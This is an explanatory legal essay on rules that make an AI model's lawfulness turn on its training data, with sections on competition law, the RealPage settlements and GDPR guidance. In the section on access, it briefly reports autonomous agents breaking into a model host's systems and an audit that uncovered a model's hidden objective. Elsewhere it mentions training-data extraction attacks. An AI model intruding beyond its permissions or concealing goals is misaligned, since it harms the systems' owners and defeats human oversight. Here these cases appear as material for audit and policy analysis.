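# Laws that make an AI model's legality depend on its training data, and whether that data can be verified

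## How a law can turn on training data, and what then has to be proved

Training-input rules are laws, court orders and proposals under which whether it is legal to make, use, sell or export an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends on the data used to train it. They appear in competition law, privacy law, copyright and export control. In an early example from 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, accused Cambridge Analytica of harvesting Facebook users' personal information by deception. The FTC ordered the company to delete the information and any algorithms it had built from it, as Wilf-Townsend recounts in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). This was the first FTC order to require the deletion of algorithms as well as data.

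Every such rule requires someone to show with evidence which data the developer used. They usually have to do this after training has ended, and the model contains no list of its sources.

### How training turns data into weights

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5. Changing its two numbers to get 4x + 7 changes the output for an input of 3 from 11 to 19. A large language model has billions of such numbers, which start out random, so its output is gibberish at first. Training repeatedly runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the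 example is a stretch of text and the expected output is the next word.

Once training ends, the developer can delete the data and the model still works. No weight corresponds to any one document, because each document changed many weights slightly and later documents changed the same weights again.

The weights could not hold all the training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model must have stored whatever it can predict about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper mentions a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since none of the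 test models had more than 1.5 billion weights. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports roughly 0.8 bits per weight in an experiment with random labels, which would leave even less room for the training data.

An average doesn't show how the bits are spread, though. For most text, learning general patterns such as grammar and common facts is enough to reduce the error. For a serial number, or a legal notice that recurs thousands of times, storing the string itself also reduces the error. Training can use either method, so some items end up in the weights almost whole. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 word-for-word training examples from ChatGPT, a case Wilf-Townsend cites to show that personal information can remain in a model after the dataset is deleted.

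Morris and colleagues define memorisation in terms of compression. They first count the bits needed to encode a passage using a reference model that captures what text of this kind generally looks like. They then count the bits needed when the trained model is also available. If the counts are 100 and 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits of that passage. The subtraction matters because a model can produce a correct string without having stored it, as when it works out a sum that appeared nowhere in its training data.

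### Four legal designs

A law can forbid the act of training, or the copying that comes before it. Copyright claims usually take this form, though in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American case about books, how the company had obtained its copies also mattered. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a wrong is complete at the moment of copying, so deleting the dataset or filtering the model's outputs later may reduce the damages but does not undo the infringement, just as returning stolen goods does not undo a theft. Their premise that unlicensed training infringes copyright is disputed, but the point about timing does not depend on it. The developer has already committed whatever act of training the law forbids by the time there is a model to examine.

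A second kind of law makes it illegal to use, sell or export the finished model, but doesn't restrict the training itself. The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban the use or distribution of any pricing algorithm that "was trained with nonpublic competitor data". Liability then extends to people who did not train the algorithm, such as businesses that subscribe to pricing software, and they may not know what data the vendor used.

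Disclosure duties let a developer train on whatever other laws allow, but require it to describe the data to an authority or to the public. The same bill would let federal officials demand a written description of an algorithm's training data, certified by a senior officer under penalty of perjury. A developer violates such a duty by staying silent or making a false statement. An official who suspects a false statement still needs an independent way to find out what data the developer used.

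Finally, a regulator or court can order a company to delete a model, or to retrain it without certain data, because of a past wrong, often in how the company collected the data. The FTC's Cambridge Analytica order covered work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, and later orders use similar wording. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful record in a vast dataset is enough to bring the model under the order, even if the record contributed nothing to it.

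Other rules depend only on what a model does. A fairness rule, for example, might limit the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. An auditor can measure that gap by submitting cases and comparing the answers, without knowing how the model was trained. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated such audits on 1,650 small models. More queries and more computing power improved the audits' accuracy more than access to the models' internals did.

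In general, nobody can enforce a training-input rule by querying the model. Utsunomiya and colleagues use the term "output equivalence" for the assumption, common among engineers, that a model is compliant if it behaves exactly like one that was never trained on the disputed data. Suppose a developer achieves this perfectly, so that both models give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every possible input. A training-input rule may still make one lawful and the other unlawful, although a rule about behaviour would treat them alike. An investigator could not tell which is which by querying them.

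### The four facts

Depending on its design, a rule may call for proof of up to four facts.

*Inclusion* means that a given item was in the training data. Text circulates in near-copies, so inclusion depends on what counts as a match, and developers use different thresholds. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) notes that OpenAI has counted matching runs of 50 characters, while Meta, for its Llama 3 model, counted runs of eight tokens. The paper also finds that a model may complete a text word for word without having been explicitly trained on it, so such a completion does not by itself prove inclusion.

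*Legal status* is the property that makes the data matter in law, such as being nonpublic, pirated or processed without a legal basis. It depends on contracts, consents and how the developer got the file, none of which the model's weights record.

*Retention* means that the finished model still holds the item in recoverable form. It decided part of *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a 2025 English case in which a photo agency argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge held that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory), and that copying during training was not enough to make it an infringing copy. Getty has permission to appeal, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The US Copyright Office's view is that weights can contain copies of works that a model has memorised,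 according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The two positions are compatible if memorisation varies from work to work, in which case retention has to be proved with evidence about particular items.

*Effect on outputs* means whether, and by how much, the item changed what the model produces. The FTC's wording makes this irrelevant. But traditional disgorgement, which strips a wrongdoer of illicit gains, requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and Wilf-Townsend wants courts to apply similar proportionality to deletion orders. If they do, effect will have to be proved as well.

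These facts can be very different from one another, as a hypothetical case shows. A software company sells a model that recommends rents. A landlord, Harbour Homes, suspects the company trained it on a file of 400 Harbour leases, which a rival's property manager had passed along.

If a training log contains the file's name, it proves that the file was included in training but leaves its legal status open, because Harbour may have advertised the same rents on a public website. Suppose instead that the file is plainly confidential and an email shows that the company received it. This evidence proves legal status and possession, but the company may have left the file on a disk and never trained on it.

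Suppose next that nobody disputes that the 400 leases were in the training data or what their legal status is, and that they were among ten million. Experts try for weeks to get a single lease out of the model and fail, so Harbour has no evidence that the model retained any of them. Harbour needs nothing more if the rule bans models "trained with" such data, but it has no case yet if the rule covers only models that contain a copy.

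If somebody types in the address of a Harbour flat and the model returns $2,315, the exact rent in the lease, that does not prove the lease was in the training data. A good pricing model might reach $2,315 from the rents next door without having stored anything about this flat. If the model reproduced an odd clause with Harbour's own spelling mistake in it, that would be much stronger evidence that the wording was in the training data, though the text might have come from a tenant who posted the lease online.

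Whether the file affects the model's recommendations is a separate question from whether it was included in training or can be recovered from the weights. If the company retrains the model without the file and every recommendation stays the same to the dollar, the file was included but had no effect. If Harbour instead owns the only penthouses in the city, the file shifts every penthouse recommendation, even though no one can recover a single lease from the weights.

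### Who can look at what

The facts an investigator can establish depend heavily on what they can access. With query-only access, they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the probability the model gave to each word. Access to the weights, the numbers the model uses in its calculations, also lets an expert run the model privately, study its internal calculations and compare it with other models. Access to the data means having the training files or reliable records of them.

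Specialists tend to distinguish between black-box and white-box access, but they disagree about where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A separate category is more useful for training-input rules, because anyone can download the weights of an openly released model without getting a record of the sources of its training data.

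*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical outside regulator as having only a model's inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, with anything deeper requiring the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Companies resist giving that access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. The same paper cites an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

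### Error rates and standards of proof

Much of the technical evidence about training data is statistical. A general claim of accuracy can hide a test's false positive rate, which is the share of items not used in training that the test wrongly reports as used. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, gives the example of a home pregnancy test that its maker advertised as 99.5% accurate. The figure was based on 200 results, only two of them from women who were not pregnant, so the maker knew almost nothing about false positives.

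Even a test with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the files it flags if few of the files tested were used in training. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of the files a developer did use. If 100 of 10,000 lease files were in the training data, the test would flag 90 of those and 99 of the others, so more than half of its flags would be false.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. In the manual's example, the trial of Benjamin Spock, the jury panel of 350 people included 102 women. If the clerk had drawn the panel at random from a population that was half female, a gap that large from the expected 175 would arise about four times in a quadrillion. In a dispute over training data, the null hypothesis is normally that the developer did not use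 the item. A p-value of 0.01 then means that a model trained without the item would give a result at least that strong one time in a hundred. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that the item was used. The p-value also does not account for a badly chosen comparison. For instance, the files that stand in for unused data may be newer than the disputed one and differ from it for that reason.

Lawyers are prone to the same mistake, because the civil standard of proof sounds like a percentage. In most American civil cases a party must prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii explains to jurors as "more probably true than not true". In *Giles v. Wyeth*, a 2007 case that the manual cites in its discussion of this mistake, a plaintiff argued that a p-value of 0.15 amounted to 85% certainty and therefore met the standard. A p-value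 alone cannot establish that, because the probability of a claim depends on all the evidence, including how likely the claim was before anyone ran a test.

"Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard than preponderance. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, requires a firm belief that the facts are "highly probable", which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that preponderance is the default and that courts depart from it only where a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases of unusual government coercion.

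The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. It usually rests on the party that brings the claim, but a legislature can move it. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a firm that merely used a forbidden pricing algorithm could face a presumption of price-fixing. To rebut it, the firm would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it did not know, or could not reasonably have known, about the competitor data. If nobody can find out what data went into a model, accusers who bear the burden will rarely win, while shifting it to users may make firms liable that did nothing wrong.

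Courts are unlikely to correct this imbalance on their own. The workers in *E.M.D. Sales* wanted their employer to meet the higher standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, noting that employers have the same advantage in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. AI developers control training records in much the same way, and on the Court's reasoning that control would not be enough to raise the standard they have to meet.

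## Competition law: pricing models trained on rivals' data

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two landlords who set their rents separately do not break it, even if the rents are equal. Pricing software makes the law harder to apply because two landlords who never speak to each other can send their lease records to the same vendor, whose model then advises them both. A legislature can respond by broadening the definition of an agreement or by banning the use of rivals' data. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025 (S. 232) would do both.

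### The Senate bill

The ban in section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill covers pricing algorithms that use, incorporate or are trained on nonpublic competitor data. A pricing algorithm is any computational process that recommends or sets a price or commercial term, so a spreadsheet formula would qualify. "Price" includes what a firm pays its workers. Data is nonpublic if ordinary people cannot readily find or obtain it, even if names have been removed. Competitor data is data from someone who competes in the same market or a related one. The bill exempts information that reveals no competitor's underlying data, such as news reports and generalized survey results.

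In the Harbour Homes example, a landlord's 400 leases may have reached a software vendor. The ban would cover the discounts Harbour gave privately but not the rents it advertised online. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an average rent calculated from ten landlords' leases. The leases are nonpublic, but the exemption might apply if nobody can work back from the average to any one landlord.

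Section 4 applies no matter how old the data is, how little of it was used, or whether it affected any price. One ten-year-old lease among ten million records would be enough to trigger the ban, much as under the "no bad bytes" orders that Wilf-Townsend describes. The ban would start 90 days after enactment. Because it covers the use of a model that "was trained" on such data, it would also apply to models whose training finished long before.

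The FTC or the Attorney General could sue for at least $10,000 for each day of violation, or for the total price of everything the defendant sold using the algorithm. For a landlord who used one for a year to let 500 flats at $2,000 a month, the daily penalties would total at least $3.65 million and the rent would total $12 million.

Section 5 would also have courts presume an agreement in Sherman Act cases, which is usually the hardest part of a price-fixing case to prove. The plaintiff would first have to prove that the algorithm used the forbidden data, since the presumption applies only to algorithms that would violate section 4. Against a user, the plaintiff would also have to show that someone else used the same algorithm in the same or a related market. Against a vendor, it would be enough to show that two or more customers used the algorithm in the same or a related market, or that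 the vendor intended them to.

The bill's one defence, that the firm "did not have actual knowledge or could not have reasonably known" about the data, is open only to firms that neither developed nor distributed the algorithm. Read literally, the "or" means that lacking actual knowledge is enough, even if the firm never asked its vendor an obvious question, which is probably not what the sponsors want. The defence also removes only the presumption. Section 4 has no knowledge requirement, so a subscriber deceived by its vendor could still owe the daily penalty. A vendor that bought a dataset in good faith, unaware that it contained prohibited data, could not use the defence.

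Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced S. 232 in the 119th Congress. If the bill does not become law before that Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the RealPage judgment allows

A much narrower rule already binds one company, RealPage, a Texas firm that is the largest American supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential records to advise their competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set out settlement terms in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage admitted nothing, and in a statement the company published, its lawyer denied any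 wrongdoing and thanked the department for its willingness to "bless the legality" of RealPage's product changes.

The terms distinguish *runtime operation*, when the software produces a rent for a particular building, from *model training*, the earlier analysis of data that creates or adjusts the models the software relies on. RealPage generally may not use rival landlords' nonpublic data at runtime, but it may use some of it in training, under four paragraphs of the judgment.

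Paragraph IV.A.3 lets RealPage train on other landlords' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease, meaning one still in force. Whether a lease is active depends on the end date the landlord or manager entered. However, a lease doesn't count as active, whatever its end date, if it appears in a database backup that was at least 16 months old when RealPage put the model into use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) justifies this exception with federal statistics showing that 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases run longer, so a 16-month-old backup will contain almost no leases still in force.

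Suppose RealPage puts a retrained model into use on 1 July 2026. The table shows how paragraph IV.A.3 would apply to six records about other landlords' flats. The records of the four dated leases are assumed to have been made on the day each lease began, and their age is counted back from 1 July. The judgment gives no reference date for the 12-month limit, so counting from 1 July is open to argument.

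| Record | Age on 1 July 2026 | Usable in training? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lease from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026 | 16 months | Yes: old enough, and the lease has ended |
| B. Lease from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 9 months | No: the lease has ended, but the record is too recent |
| C. Lease from 1 May 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 14 months | No: old enough, but the lease is still in force |
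| D. Lease from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026 | 18 months | Yes, if it appears in a backup from 1 March 2025 or earlier; otherwise no |
| E. A rival's 2022 lease, typed into the software by a landlord | About 4 years | No: the exception for old data does not cover data that landlords enter about rivals |
| F. Rent advertised on a listing site in June 2026 | 1 month | Yes: the data is public |

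The rent in Record D is the same number whether or not RealPage kept an early backup, so training on it changes the model's weights in the same way. Yet the training is lawful in one case and a breach in the other. An inspector could not tell which case applied by examining the finished model, and would need the backup and its date.

RealPage's main product relies on three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. The other two predict whether an existing tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal rent and one after. Paragraph IV.A.4 lets RealPage use other landlords' rental prices only in the last model, which cannot work without them. RealPage could therefore use the rent in record A to learn how tenants respond to renewal offers, but not to calculate a market rent.

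Paragraph IV.A.5 limits how geographically specific the models can be. If record A concerns a flat in Charlotte, the three existing models are allowed to learn something about North Carolina from it, but nothing specific to Charlotte. Any future model trained on such data must not distinguish between places within the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice reasoned that states tend to be larger than the largest local rental market in its complaint, so statewide patterns are unlikely to help landlords in one city align their rents.

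Paragraph IV.A.6 requires RealPage to retrain the affected models on data that complies. Deleting the old files would not satisfy this requirement, nor would unlearning, which means adjusting an existing model to remove the influence of some data. The deadline was 180 days after the court entered an interim order, which it did well before the final judgment.

### Loopholes and oversight

The American Antitrust Institute (AAI), a non-profit group that favours strong enforcement, thinks the terms may not work. It worries partly about data that landlords collect on their rivals and enter themselves, as in record E. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one of them could gather the others' plans and enter them. *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) describes this as an exception that RealPage can use both at runtime and in training. The comments are right about runtime,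 at least for the landlord who entered the data, but they seem to be mistaken about training, because paragraph IV.A.3 expressly bans training on this data.

Their other, more serious textual point is that "subject property" is ambiguous. The restrictions cover data from "unaffiliated" properties, whose owner differs from the owner of a "subject property", which is one that the software prices. If that means only the building being priced at a given moment, every other landlord's data is unaffiliated and the limits apply to it. If it means every building RealPage prices, the limits might cover only data from landlords who are not customers, leaving the customers' own data free for use. The institute believes the narrower meaning is correct, but expects RealPage to adopt whichever reading suits it. The training limits use the same definitions, so they have the same ambiguity.

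In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice answered eight comments and maintained that the settlement was adequate. Under the proposed judgment, courts must interpret the terms in light of their pro-competitive purpose, and can hold RealPage in contempt of a term that is reasonably specific even if it is not "clear and unambiguous on its face". That would make the customer-friendly reading risky to rely on.

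RealPage must pay for a court-appointed monitor for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code, and demand documents showing how the company trains its models and whether it is using nonpublic data. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The compliance officer also signs, but for paragraph IV.A.3 attests only to "reasonable steps". The government needs to prove a breach only by a preponderance of the evidence, and RealPage has given up the right to argue for a higher standard.

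This is far more access than an outside plaintiff would normally get, and it suits the rule because a monitor can check lease end dates, backup dates and training code in company records. But the judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it early, so RealPage may have to comply for two and a half years or more without a monitor.

### The landlords' settlements

Landlords who used RealPage's software have accepted terms that are stricter on paper. LivCor, a Chicago company that manages and owns apartments, settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) bars LivCor from training its own pricing models for use in those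 states on outsiders' nonpublic data "in any way", with no exception for old data. LivCor may not even pool rents or occupancy rates from buildings it manages for different owners, though it may pool other private records from those buildings, such as the number of enquiries from tenants.

LivCor also may not buy software that another company trained on nonpublic data, other than data belonging to the owner of the building in question. But the judgment makes a large exception for any product that complies with the RealPage judgment. LivCor may therefore use a RealPage model trained on Record A, though it could not use that record in a model of its own. LivCor must get other vendors to certify that their software complies, but it no longer needs a certificate for RealPage's software now that the court has entered the RealPage judgment. The states are relying on RealPage's monitor instead.

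Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, agreed to similar limits in July 2026. Under the agreement, Willow Bridge's own product cannot use third-party nonpublic data in training or at runtime, and the company must have a monitor if it uses outside software without an adequate certificate (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026). The proposed judgment (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) narrows the ban by not counting data as nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. Under S. 232 the same data might well be nonpublic, because few members of the public could easily access an expensive subscription service. The same file in a training log could therefore count as nonpublic under one rule but not the other.

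The federal settlement with RealPage has not ended the company's dispute with the states. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to the broadcaster WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. RealPage argues that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

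### Training, or only pricing?

A rule that covers only the data software uses at runtime is much easier to check than one that covers training data. An inspector can have the software price a building, change a rival's rent in the data it draws on, and run it again. If the recommendation changes, the software is using the rival's rent. To run the equivalent test for training data, the inspector would have to retrain the model without the rival's records, which requires the developer's data, code and computers.

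State and city laws on rent-setting software differ in how explicitly they cover training. New York's 2025 statute expressly includes training an algorithm on landlords' information as part of a "coordinating function," which also involves collecting that information from several landlords and recommending rents. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance instead describes the banned software by the calculations it performs on nonpublic competitor data to advise landlords, and Philadelphia adopted a similar ban the same year. A vendor could argue that this wording doesn't cover a model that was trained on such data but no longer performs calculations on it. A city could reply that training is itself a calculation done to advise landlords.

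Liability under California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, depends much less on the data. The law covers pricing tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitor data, whether or not that data is public. But using or distributing such a tool is unlawful only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or where someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. A plaintiff may therefore find it easier to show that a tool was trained on competitor data than to prove an agreement or coercion.

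In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests had sued a software vendor and several Las Vegas hotels that licensed its pricing product. By the time of the appeal, they no longer claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another, or that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with the others. They argued that the licences, taken together, restrained trade. The court disagreed because each hotel had bought a tool to help with its own pricing and remained free to ignore the advice.

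### The argument over banning inputs

*Gibson* provides the strongest argument for an input ban. If rivals can each license the same software without agreeing to do so, a law that depends on agreement will miss some cases in which their prices rise together. A ban on the data can be enforced without proving an agreement or estimating what rents would have been otherwise. It also reflects a principle that the U.S. Department of Justice used to guide the RealPage terms, that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' confidential data. Landlords have more reason to compete for tenants when they can't see each other's private figures.

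The guests in *Gibson* would probably still have lost under S. 232, because they had no evidence that the software had used or learned from rivals' confidential data and so could not have triggered the presumption. Under an input ban, the plaintiff no longer has to prove an agreement but does have to prove what data the software used. This helps plaintiffs when the vendor's contracts openly provide for data sharing, as RealPage's did, but does little for them when the vendor denies using rivals' data and holds the records.

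One objection to a total ban is that old data may do little harm. A landlord can infer less about a competitor's next move from last year's rents than from this week's, and the department accepted this when it allowed data over 12 months old. A total ban may also favour big landlords, who have plenty of their own records. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, the RealPage terms let the software use a different owner's data from another metropolitan area, partly so that smaller landlords can use the software at all.

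A model can be useful for pricing without storing any particular rent. RealPage's renewal model learns how likely tenants are to stay after a rent increase of a given size, and that relationship may change slowly. Ageing the data by a year keeps current prices out of the model but could leave most of what the model learns intact. Whether this hurts tenants is a separate question, since a landlord could learn some of it from its own buildings. The 12-month threshold looks like a workable compromise, but the department describes its terms as specific to this industry and these facts, so the threshold doesn't establish that year-old data is harmless in general.

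The American Antitrust Institute makes the opposite objection, that an input ban does too little. In its hypothetical example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every customer in a city. Each landlord knows that its competitors are probably seeing the same advice, so each can safely raise rents by 10%. The rent on a $2,000 flat rises to $2,200, although the model has used no nonpublic data at any stage. The institute also points out that RealPage can add detailed, current, local public data to whatever old records it may still use.

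This seems right, so clean training data does not prove that prices are competitive. But that is more a reason to have other rules as well than a reason to reject this one. The RealPage judgment also bars the company from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations, and requires any cap on how fast a recommended rent can fall to match the cap on how fast it can rise. S. 232 would leave the existing antitrust laws in place alongside its ban. The institute proposes to keep monitoring rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. That test doesn't require knowing what the training data was, but it does require estimating what competitive rents would be, which a court can avoid under an input ban.

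## Privacy law: models built from unlawfully used personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is a "controller" and needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Training counts as processing, so a developer that trains on personal data without a legal basis breaks the law during training.

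It is less clear whether anyone may use a model after it has been trained on unlawfully used personal data. In September 2024 the Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its guidance for those authorities, the board answered that this depends mostly on whether the model still holds personal data. If it does, running the model is a new act of processing and needs its own legal basis. If it doesn't, the GDPR does not apply to running it.

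### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB calls a model that holds no personal data "anonymous". Some models can never qualify, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. For most others, regulators should consider how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and how likely it is that queries would produce such data, on purpose or by accident. Both probabilities must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used.

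When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider who might get hold of it and all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost and the technology available. A model might therefore count as anonymous while only a company's employees can reach it, but not once the company publishes its weights. A model can also stop being anonymous as attacks improve, because resisting today's attacks doesn't show that it will resist new ones.

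The controller has to prove that the model is anonymous. The EDPB lists evidence that regulators should look for, such as how the developer chose and filtered its sources, what privacy techniques it used in training, and who attacked the model and with what results. The list also includes the ratio of training data to weights, but a high ratio is weak evidence when the test applies to each person separately. An output filter makes it harder to get personal data through queries, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data.

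A regulator can find that a controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if the documents do not let the regulator confirm that the safeguards worked. The regulator does not have to extract any names from the model. In the United States, however, the plaintiff usually bears the burden of proof.

### Who may use the model afterwards

If the 400 Harbour Homes leases contain tenants' names and incomes, and the software company trained on them without a legal basis, the result depends on which of the EDPB's three scenarios applies.

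In the first scenario, the model retains some of the tenants' data and the company runs it itself. The unlawful training does not automatically make this use unlawful, and regulators should decide case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, a regulator weighing its interests against the tenants' counts the earlier breach against the company. Once a regulator has responded to the unlawful training by ordering the company to delete the tenants' data, the company cannot keep processing that data in the model.

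In the second, a landlord acquires the same model and runs it. The landlord is now a controller too, and must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects it to have checked whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if using the model poses a greater risk to the tenants. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

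These checks will mostly catch problems that are already public. A landlord can search for past rulings and ask the vendor for its list of sources, but is unlikely to uncover an infringement the vendor has hidden.

In the third scenario, the company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach "should not" affect its later use. If a landlord types in a new applicant's income, the GDPR applies to that information, but the unlawful training does not make processing it unlawful. The company still has to show with evidence that the model is anonymous.

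A regulator can act against the original training in all three scenarios. It can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. Relevant factors include the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether retraining would fix the problem.

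Under the opinion's wording, even an anonymous model could face an erasure order, because the EDPB preserves these powers in the third scenario too. But such an order would be hard to justify when the model poses little risk to the people in the data. National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### The dispute over whether weights hold personal data

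Before the EDPB issued its opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had taken a very different view in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which argued that language models store no personal data. A model handles "Mia Müller" as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", not as a name, and training adjusts how likely one fragment is to follow another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike the fragment "ller", each of those relates to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

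If this is right, nobody can demand that a developer erase their personal data from the weights, and unlawful training does not affect whether others may use the model. The developer would still be liable for the training, and whoever ran a chatbot would be responsible for the personal data in its inputs and outputs.

The argument from fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file. The file stores Mia Müller's name as a series of numbers, none of which refers to her, yet it clearly contains her name. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can get the data back out. The HmbBfDI correctly replies that, unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that restores its training data in full. But the GDPR protects individuals, so one recoverable record can be enough.

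The HmbBfDI's arguments about proof are stronger. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and outsiders seldom have the training data needed to check whether it did. Extraction attacks also take skill and money, and some may be illegal under German law. These obstacles are legally relevant because the Court of Justice disregards means of identification that are unlawful or need disproportionate effort.

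In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), a submission to Germany's federal regulator, law professor Pesch writes that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pre-trained language models. A prompt as simple as "Who is ...?" can be enough to extract personal data from a chatbot. But Pesch accepts that a model could count as anonymous despite some extractable data, if identifying anyone is unlikely in practice. A transcription feature in a messaging app, for example, is far less likely to reveal personal data than a public chatbot. The law firm VISCHER also argues, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), that whether a language model contains personal data depends on who writes the inputs and who has access to the outputs.

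The case-by-case view is more convincing than that of Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), which may have abandoned its view. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so expressly at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025.

If a model's weights can hold personal data, people may be able to demand that the developer remove theirs. Pesch considers removal laborious but usually possible. However, removing one person's data may make other people's data easier to extract, so Pesch would accept output filters as an adequate substitute in some cases.

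### Recent decisions and the Digital Omnibus

The Cologne case concerned Meta's plan to train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court for an urgent order to stop it, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. Pesch calls the ruling an extreme example of weighing interests on unsupported assertions, and suspects the judges did not understand that Meta was training a general-purpose model. Because Meta had announced what data it would use, the court did not have to establish this and only had to decide whether the use was lawful.

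In April 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to identify a legal basis for processing personal data. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

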